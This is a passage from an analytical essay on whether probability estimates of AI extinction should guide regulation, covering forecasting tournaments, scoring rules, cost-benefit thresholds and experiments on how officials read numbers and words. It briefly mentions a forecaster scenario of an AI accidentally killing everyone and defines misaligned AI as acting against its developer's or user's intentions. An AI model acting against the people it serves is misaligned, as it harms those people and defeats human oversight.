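Without frequencies or a model, forecasters rely on subjective probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers" and cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. Even there, a quarter of the AI experts gave figures at least a hundred times those of the lowest quarter of superforecasters. The forecasters' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how AI might cause a disaster. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than a reader's.

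The forecasters' estimates differ a hundredfold, so some must be badly wrong, but they can still be useful for some decisions. The hypothetical $2 billion rule, if it removes a tenth of the risk, breaks even at a baseline of 0.2 percent a year, and informed people disagree about whether the risk is that high. A $2 million rule with the same effect would break even at 0.0002 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate is well above that, even though it excludes disasters short of extinction. An official could adopt the cheaper rule without deciding which forecasters to believe, although the superforecasters with the lowest estimates, which were practically zero, might still object.

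Numbers also expose mistakes that words would hide. To show how probabilities help, one defender of forecasting imagines a person who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies an estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times her original one. If she had said "extremely unlikely" and "more worrying", nobody could have caught the error. The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows how easily someone who works with probabilities can write down a tiny one without checking it against anything.

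Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees that probability suits the subject badly, but he wants more numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief is one in six. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. The gap between the two is ignorance, which a single probability does not show.

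Lohn applies this to two groups in an earlier study, one of which put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and the other at 25 percent. He shows that both groups could, in principle, have the same Belief of 0.05 percent. The first would be about 50 percent certain that no catastrophe will happen. The second would have almost no evidence either way, and its 25 percent would come from a tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe and a slightly larger amount against. An official would want to know if the second group meant this, because having so little evidence is more a reason to fund research than to assume a one-in-four risk.

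Lohn's method also has problems when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. If the analyst treats the rest of each answer as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the analyst treats it as certainty that nothing will happen, the result is about 4 percent under one standard rule and 3 percent under another. Lohn admits that these techniques can produce strange results and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. An agency can't use a Plausibility in a cost-benefit analysis, but the two extra questions take little effort to ask, and the answers would show the agency how far it can rely on the probability.

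### Can a track record identify the better forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute a common reason for trusting superforecasters on AI, which is that they did well on other questions. They argue that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something as different as AI extinction. They also make the mathematical claim that no one can tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate small risks.

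Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1 percent, so if an event has a probability of one in a million, G says 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that a tendency to overestimate small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

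The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events. A forecaster who gets many coin-flip questions will score worse than one who gets many near-certainties, whatever their skill, and this noise hides F's small advantage. (With the constants worked out, separate events require about two billion forecasts under the logarithmic score, not a hundred million.) But forecasting tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on every event above 1 percent, and the noise from those events would cancel out.

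The essay does not contain the following calculation, which keeps its other assumptions and gives both forecasters the same events. For an event with true probability *p* below 1 percent, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

*p* ln(*p* / 0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / 0.99)

Averaged over all values of *p* between 0 and 1 percent, this comes to about 0.0025 per event. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about 0.0025. For F to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so the number of events is

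1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,080

Only one event in a hundred falls below 1 percent if the probabilities are spread evenly, so a mixed set has to be a hundred times larger, or about 108,000. The same method gives these figures for the Brier score:

| Events forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events for F and G (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
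| Same events, probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

These are one-sided tests that use the normal approximation. Only about five of the 1,080 events would happen, so luck matters more than it does under the approximation, and a more exact calculation raises the logarithmic figures by roughly a quarter. Even so, a determined organization could collect 1,400 resolved questions about rare events and detect G's habit.

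Testing forecasters on other rare events couldn't validate a forecast of extinction. Such a test can identify someone who rounds every smaller probability up to 1 percent, but identifying someone who never goes below one in 10,000 would take over 100,000 events, all less likely than that. The questions would also have to be about events whose outcomes can be observed, such as bank failures, earthquakes and coups. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on all of them and still be wrong about AI by a factor of a thousand because of one mistaken belief about how AI systems behave. And if extinction did occur, no one would be left to score the forecast.

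Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the statistical problem, but their conclusion about extinction holds because of their simpler point that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. The overstatement matters more for smaller AI disasters. For example, an agency that wanted probabilities for AI-enabled attacks on power grids could reasonably prefer forecasters with a long record of forecasting rare cyberattacks.

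### Reasons to expect inflated figures

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to think AI might change it for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among safety researchers. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. Failed predictions would reveal a shared bias in most fields, but no outcome ever corrects it in this one, and participants in the tournament rarely changed their minds.

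Some tournaments avoid the long wait for results by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' estimates. This method, called reciprocal scoring, worked about as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But once a tournament has published its median estimates, the easiest way to predict other forecasters is to start from those medians. Future estimates might then converge without anyone learning anything about AI, and an official could mistake the convergence for growing confidence.

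All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the error is. The survey evidence also counts against the selection argument, since respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Other biases could make estimates too low, because researchers whose salaries depend on building AI have a reason to believe it is safe.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments is less of an objection than it seems. They say it is rational for an uncertain forecaster to report the higher end of her range, because under the logarithmic score a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They explain in a note that the rule rewards reporting the mean of her beliefs, whereas they think the median may be closer to what people intend by a "true belief". If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent,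 the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 3.4 percent. The mean is the right figure for a cost-benefit analysis, so forecasters who respond to the scoring rule in this way are giving the agency what it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside. They argue that advocates have to defend high estimates because they are using them to justify restrictions. If low estimates were being used to restrict people, Narayanan and Kapoor would examine those just as hard. Their essay depends more on this claim about who owes whom a justification than on any of the statistics.

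### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must give people reasons for restricting what they may do. They draw on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a ban would take something valuable from many people and companies. An official who relied on a forecast could only give them the forecaster's explanation, and "experienced forecasters feel that it's about 3 percent" is a weak justification for the ban.

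This objection would hold even if the 3 percent were correct. It also explains why the authors accept some policies more readily than others. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), a longer statement of their views, contrasts a license requirement for AI developers with public funding for defenses against AI risks. Only the license requirement takes away a freedom, and the authors see no way to include the harm of an illegitimate restriction in a cost-benefit formula. They add that many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they found the justification unconvincing and thought the state was exceeding its authority. The authors offer no survey to support this impression of their allies.

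The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to become superhuman within years, doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle consistently. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that they want to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination, and asks whether rules for that purpose would satisfy people who hold different beliefs about discrimination. The challenge is fair, but the two cases differ because a regulator can show a company a hiring system that rejected qualified applicants but can't show it an extinction that AI caused.

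The principle also considers only the developer's side. A developer can reasonably reject a restriction that rests on a guess, but a person who never agreed to the development of a dangerous technology can also reasonably ask why she should bear the risk, and being told that nobody could calculate it won't satisfy her. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that liberal states require more justification for restricting an activity than for permitting it. Many people accept that for ordinary products. It is less obvious for a product that might kill people who never bought it, and governments don't usually approve a nuclear reactor just because its neighbors can't prove that it will melt down.

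The principle rules out less than the essay's title suggests. An official who accepts it can't impose a burdensome restriction on the strength of a bare probability, but she can still use a probability, with its reasons, to decide which AI risks to study first, how much to spend on emergency planning or whether to hold a hearing. A researcher who fears that regulators will use her estimate as the sole ground for a ban could say so in the submission.

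### What the essay allows

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasters publishing extinction estimates as academic work, and they think companies may find the estimates helpful. They write that policymakers are responsible for misusing probabilities, and that forecasters should explain their process and evidence so that officials can judge whether the justification is good enough. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this. They want officials to ignore surveys that only collect researchers' answers and report the combined result, which would exclude the AI Impacts figures.

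Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of milestones, such as AI performance on a test or the effect of AI on employment. These events resolve within years, so forecasters can build a meaningful track record, but the milestones are hard to define well. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it gave policymakers very little information, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. They would prefer forecasts of things like changes in the labor market or military spending on AI, although those are harder to define.

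Milestone forecasts could help an agency decide when a rule should take effect. For example, it might require stricter testing once AI systems can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided, and use forecasts to plan for that date. But to show that the rule's benefits justify its costs, the agency would still need to know how likely harm is after the milestone, and critics of extinction estimates say nobody can provide that probability.

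They recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also oppose restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. Several readers objected, asking how anyone can know that a restriction would increase the risk of extinction if nobody can estimate that risk. One of them wanted the recommended policies to also do well if the risk is high.

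The objection is a good one. Someone who doesn't know the size of the risk can still argue that a restriction would backfire, for instance by showing that it would push development to careless firms. But that argument needs evidence about how firms would respond, which is also very uncertain. Unreliable estimates are no more a reason to leave AI alone than a reason to restrict it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes further and argues for precautions and urgent study if there is even a 1 percent chance that a technology humanity might not survive will be developed within a decade. This standard doesn't require a probability of extinction, but someone must still judge whether the chance of developing such a technology is above or below 1 percent.

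### Speculative risks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the authors added an argument about the kind of uncertainty involved. The paper presents AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, a technology that will change society over decades and that people can keep under control. The authors define a speculative risk as one where we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but could find out through more research. Their example is the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war, the authors say, is different, because an estimate of 10 percent over a decade mostly reflects events that haven't been determined yet. They class a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer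 or user, as a speculative risk.

They also think that even the direction of an AI policy's effects is uncertain, and they call the whole cost-benefit approach unviable.

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI. The middle half of estimates on Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. A being with perfect foreknowledge would put the probability of either catastrophe at 0 or 100 percent. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but regards this as a difference of degree.

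It also compares the dismissal of speculative risks with attitudes to Covid-19 in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others thought this relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had inside. The group admits that it picked a case in which the worriers were right, and mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a counterexample. Two cases can't show how often speculative fears come true, but they do show that dismissing a risk as too speculative is sometimes a very serious mistake.

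Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is useful, although it doesn't change the expected loss. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that catastrophic misalignment is impossible and a 20 percent chance that the risk is 5 percent. Her overall risk is 1 percent, and for a decision she has to make today, that is equivalent to a risk that everyone agrees is 1 percent. But research could reveal whether catastrophic misalignment is possible, so she has a reason to fund that research, and to delay expensive measures if the answer is likely to arrive before the danger does. The YR4 example is also an odd choice for critics of numerical estimates, because astronomers published a probability for a risk that might have been zero and revised it as they learned more. They could do so because they had a good model of orbits, and AI researchers have no such model of misalignment.

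By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting less emphasis on probabilities and more on the drawbacks of intervention. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that the dangers of AI justify extraordinary regulation. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They accept some precaution and regard export controls on chips as a modest step. But they expect limits on access to powerful models to gain only a few months, because open models are so close behind the best closed ones. They would rather invest in resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and laboratories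 to withstand attacks from any source.

This position is more practical than the one in the 2024 essay, and it makes probabilities relevant again. If more severe restrictions require stronger justification, an official has to decide how strong the case for a particular restriction is. She can do that in words rather than numbers, but she is still judging whether the danger is big enough.

Some critics reject the authors' view of AI but accept much of their policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong, but says their policy conclusions may be correct because the West must not slow down its defenses. The AI Futures Project shares their support for transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and calls the authors "maybe 75% allies". A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, writes that their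 argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

If people who expect catastrophe and people who don't can agree on incident reporting, a researcher who supports it may not need to give a probability. They disagree about licensing, limits on releases and other measures that are hard to justify if the risk is small. A good estimate would help regulators most in deciding on those measures, but relying on a bad one would also do the most damage there.

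### Poor numbers and better policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that the estimates are unreliable, but whether policy decisions would be better without them depends on what officials would use instead.

An official who has no probability still has to accept or reject the $2 billion rule. If she decides by comparing benefits with costs, she acts as if the rule lowers the yearly risk by at least one chance in 5,000 when she accepts it, and by less than that when she rejects it. Leaving that number unstated makes it harder for anyone to challenge. The argument doesn't apply to an official who rejects a rule because the state lacks the right to impose it, since that decision involves no estimate of the risk. Similarly, a jury can acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty because the prosecution hasn't met its burden. But US agencies work under an order that tells them to compare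 benefits with costs, so most of their decisions do imply a figure.

The critics imply figures too. Narayanan and Kapoor say Lina Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their limit for optimism near 0.015 percent. In the 2025 essay, they decline to quantify probabilities but say that it describes their median outcome, and a median has half of the probability on either side. They may well be right to do so, because it is difficult to explain how worried one is without eventually using a quantity.

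They argue that the numbers should be left out because experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures and policymakers then turn the figures back into vague fears, so the numbers add only false authority. They would prefer a blunt sentence like the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, in which researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without giving a probability. They disagree with the statement but admire its honesty. Such a statement may be enough to get a legislator's attention, but it can't help an agency choose between a rule that costs $2 million and one that costs $2 billion.

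Withholding estimates could also change which numbers officials see. If the researchers who worry most about false precision stay silent, the remaining figures will come from people who worry about it less, and from surveys that Narayanan and Kapoor think officials should ignore. But a number from a careful researcher may make the whole practice seem more respectable. Either effect could be larger. The essay's main evidence of how officials treat these probabilities is a single remark by Khan, which doesn't show whether she would have judged the risk better without a number.

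## Experiments on how officials respond to numbers and to words

Khan's remark is a single anecdote, but researchers have tested how officials in other fields handle probabilities. None of these experiments asked officials about an AI catastrophe, and most used moderate probabilities. They are still relevant to the worries that a numerical estimate makes weak evidence look strong and that people's later estimates end up closer to it.

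### The same advice in two forms

National security agencies often avoid percentages because they fear a number will make guesswork look rigorous. If they are right, officials who read percentages should be more willing to act on weak evidence and less interested in collecting more. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested both predictions on officials studying at two American military colleges. Most were US officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

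In the main experiment, 208 officials read three invented cases, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each official saw the probabilities as either phrases or percentages, assigned at random. In the middling version of the hostage case, officials given phrases read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Officials given percentages read 65 percent and 80 percent. Everyone then rated their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. Another 199 officials read only that version of the hostage case, and 1,458 members of the public read all three cases online.

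| Participants | Cases | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Numbers did not make officials more eager to act. Friedman and colleagues go further and conclude that numbers make decision makers more cautious, but for officials the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the hostage case. Of the nine combinations of case and version, the main group's support for acting fell significantly only in that one. One such result in nine could be chance, but the second group of officials reproduced it at nearly the same size, about half a standard deviation. That group's support for waiting also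 rose, from 3.1 to 4.1.

However, the phrases and the percentages may not have described the same mission. For the risk of hurting civilians, the researchers replaced "unlikely" with 35 percent, the middle of its range on an official scale. A review of earlier studies found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean 16 percent, "likely" 69 percent and "very likely" 85 percent. On those readings, the phrases describe a rescue with a 59 percent chance of success and a 16 percent chance of hurting civilians, compared with 52 percent and 35 percent in the numerical version, so officials who saw the numbers had good reason to be less keen. The phrase group did see the seven terms of the scale laid out along a line, which may have brought their readings closer to the percentages the other group saw.

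Both versions also included the caveats that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information was incomplete, so the experiment tested numbers with caveats attached. The press reported many of the AI survey figures without their original caveats, and an official who reads only "10 percent" may react differently.

Extra caution could help or hurt an AI rule. An official who responded as the second group did might hold off on the $2 billion rule and ask for more research, which would disappoint a researcher who gave the number hoping for quick action.

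### When officials supply the number

An official who receives only a breakeven threshold must judge whether the rule reduces the risk by that much, so the accuracy of officials' estimates matters. Friedman and colleagues also asked the officials in their main group 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose among seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

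The officials who used percentages were less accurate than those who used phrases. Their average Brier score was 14 percent higher, meaning larger errors. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 points from 50 percent compared with 19 for the phrase group. With other ways of converting phrases to numbers, the difference in accuracy shrank to between 6 and 11 percent. The difference was no longer significant among officials who scored better than the median, so it came mainly from those who scored below it.

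The phrases helped partly because they don't allow extreme answers. "Remote" covers everything from 0 to 14 percent, so an overconfident official can't assign 1 percent to something that turns out to be true. For AI, the same scale would hide most of the disagreement. Annual baseline risks of 0.01 percent and 5 percent are both "remote", but they lead to opposite decisions on the example rule.

Skilled forecasters lose accuracy when they have to use broad categories. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the ranges covered by seven common official phrases. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, even when the researchers excluded the most extreme probabilities. This is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions than those phrases allow, at least on questions that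 resolve soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes.

Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty. An agency could easily give its staff this training before asking them whether a rule meets a threshold, although nobody knows if the benefit would carry over to a risk as unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe.

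### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

After the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, intelligence organizations adopted rules for expressing probability. Dhami and Mandel (2021) report in *Words or numbers?* that nearly all chose standardized words. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has a list of 34 terms and tells analysts not to use percentages for likelihood.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also gives each of its terms a numerical range, which the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma list. The ranges don't always match those of the intelligence scale or the way people normally use the words:

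| Term | Typical reading | Middle of the range on the intelligence scale | IPCC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% | 80% | More than 90% |
| Likely | 69% | 65% | More than 66% |
| Unlikely | 16% | 35% | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | 8% | 20% | Less than 10% |

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. According to Budescu's summary for the IPCC (2016), one group read sentences from IPCC reports and could consult a table defining the terms, while the other group's sentences gave the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". People given only the table read the terms as much closer to 50 percent than the scientists had intended, so they underestimated the likely outcomes and overestimated the unlikely ones.

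According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, putting the numerical range in the sentence raised the share of people who read the IPCC's probability terms as intended from 27 to 40 percent, so most still misread them. These readers were members of the public looking at single sentences, and an agency analyst with a week to study a submission would probably do better.

Better-chosen words also help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built word lists from evidence about how people already interpret the terms. Readers understood these lists better than the official ones used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

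Lists of this kind are of little use for an AI catastrophe unless someone adds terms for lower probabilities. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", means less than 1 percent. If a researcher used it for the baseline yearly risk, she could mean 0.01 percent or 0.9 percent. A rule that removes a tenth of that risk would produce a net loss of $1.9 billion in the first case and a net gain of $7 billion in the second.

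The wording of a small probability also affects how solid the science seems. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people inferred less agreement among scientists when an outcome was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). A researcher who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore unintentionally make her evidence seem weaker.

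### Anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on people's estimates, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

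This form of anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with 36 separate samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found strong effects on all four. Results are weaker when the number is only in the background. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but David Shanks and colleagues found little sign of such effects when they tried to reproduce them in 2020. A regulator reading a submission is closer to a participant in the wheel experiment, because she has to consider whether the estimate is too high or too low.

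Experts are only somewhat less influenced than novices by a number they are given. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents and business students inspect a house, and gave some of them a higher listing price than others. The agents' valuations differed by about 41 percent of the gap between the listing prices, and the students' by about 48 percent. Some of this influence is reasonable, because a listing price normally gives a buyer some information about the house.

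A study of American judges avoids that problem, and its subjects are more like regulators. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave federal magistrate judges a description of a serious injury and asked what damages they would award. Some judges first ruled on a plainly hopeless motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who hadn't seen the motion awarded $1,249,000.

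These experiments used prices, damages and ordinary percentages, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to very small probabilities. Suppose an official would have put the baseline risk at 0.01 percent a year, then reads "5 percent" and moves 41 percent of the way toward it, as the real estate agents did. If she thinks in differences, she ends up at about 2 percent, and the $2 billion rule, which removes a tenth of the risk, shows a net gain of nearly $19 billion. If she thinks in ratios, she ends up at about 0.13 percent, and the rule still loses $0.7 billion. The experiments above don't show which way of thinking is more realistic.

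Researchers give estimates to influence officials, and an official who moves toward one isn't necessarily making an error, since someone who knows nothing about AI should give some weight to someone who does. The danger is that she might move just as far toward an arbitrary number, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did, or give the first figure she reads more weight than a better one later in the file. Published medians could influence later forecasters in the same way.

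### Trust after a forecast seems to fail

Researchers also worry that they will lose credibility if they give a number and events appear to prove them wrong. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments on forecasts that turned out right or wrong. When forecasters gave an event a low probability and it happened, they were seen as more credible if they had used numbers rather than words, as earlier research had suggested. If the event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words were seen as more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the choice between numbers and words made no difference.

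If a researcher forecasts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the most likely outcome is that no catastrophe happens. These results suggest that people would then judge her slightly more favorably if she had used words. But Collins and Mandel's participants judged forecasts by whether the more probable outcome occurred, and the public may judge AI warnings differently. People who heard "10 percent" as a prediction of disaster might think ten years without one had discredited it, even though that was by far the more likely outcome under the forecast.

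In their second experiment, Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the recommendation. This difference matters to someone who wants to inform an agency without seeming to lobby it. But a number can sound like advice too, depending on who gives it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear catastrophe estimates as a safety alarm, much as passengers would if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff.

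Sources seem to lose little trust when they express uncertainty as a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The experiments concerned present facts, such as unemployment, with fairly narrow ranges. An honest range for AI risk might run from 0.01 to 5 percent a year, and readers could decide that a researcher who offers it knows nothing. They would be partly right, but the range would also give an agency reason not to base a $2 billion rule on its midpoint.

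### Reactions to warnings about AI

No published experiment appears to vary the stated probability of an AI catastrophe and measure which policies officials then support. Studies of AI messages have mostly varied the date of a danger or the story about it. The nearest substitute is a survey experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment but didn't change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

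The shorter dates weren't more effective either. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests people may have found it more credible. If probabilities work the same way, a startling figure may persuade people less than a modest one. But Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024 and asked about jobs, and worry about losing a job may not work like worry about dying.

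Other researchers have compared messages about extinction with messages about more immediate harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were still very concerned about harms that AI already causes after reading dramatic warnings about existential risk, contrary to some critics' fear that such warnings draw attention away from present problems. A submission could therefore probably cover both catastrophe and discrimination without the first distracting readers from the second, although nobody tested this on regulators.

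In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among 89 members of the Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend, rose from 50 to 70 percent. They picked from broad ranges, and the median moved up by only one range, from 40–60 percent to the next. The survey had no control group, and one of its authors works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI.

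Officials are harder to recruit than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that researchers have studied political elites less than the public, AI experts or business leaders. The surveys recorded local officials' views on AI, so they don't show how a numerical estimate would affect those views.

### Small probabilities of very large losses

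One real decision involved probabilities much like those in the hostage experiment. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, CIA analysts disagreed about whether he was in the compound. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the agency's deputy director put the chance at 60 percent and others put it at 40. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. Averaging the estimates did little harm in that case because they were close. An official who averaged AI risk estimates of 0.01 and 5 percent a year would get about 2.5 percent, which is half the higher estimate and 250 times the lower one.

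People also respond less to probability when an outcome frightens them. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the median student would pay $1 if the chance was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. A legislator who hears about human extinction may likewise react similarly to a 0.01 percent chance and a 5 percent chance. An agency that puts the number into the cost-benefit formula has to treat the second risk as 500 times as bad.

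The formula gives no protection if the estimate depends on how the question is asked. In the public survey that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million when respondents were asked for "1 in X" odds, with examples of rare events, instead of percentages. If extinction is valued at $3.4 quadrillion, a rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth almost $90 billion a year using the first estimate and about $145,000 a year using the second.

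The researchers changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so either could be responsible. The very low examples may have acted as anchors, or percentages may have discouraged people from answering below 1%. People who have thought about the risk for years would presumably be less affected, but even an effect ten thousand times smaller would still change their estimates by a factor of 60.

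## The US reactor safety study of 1975

People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe usually have to judge the whole event at once, which may be partly why the wording of a question can change their answers so much. Nuclear specialists once estimated reactor accidents the same way. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for Congress that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

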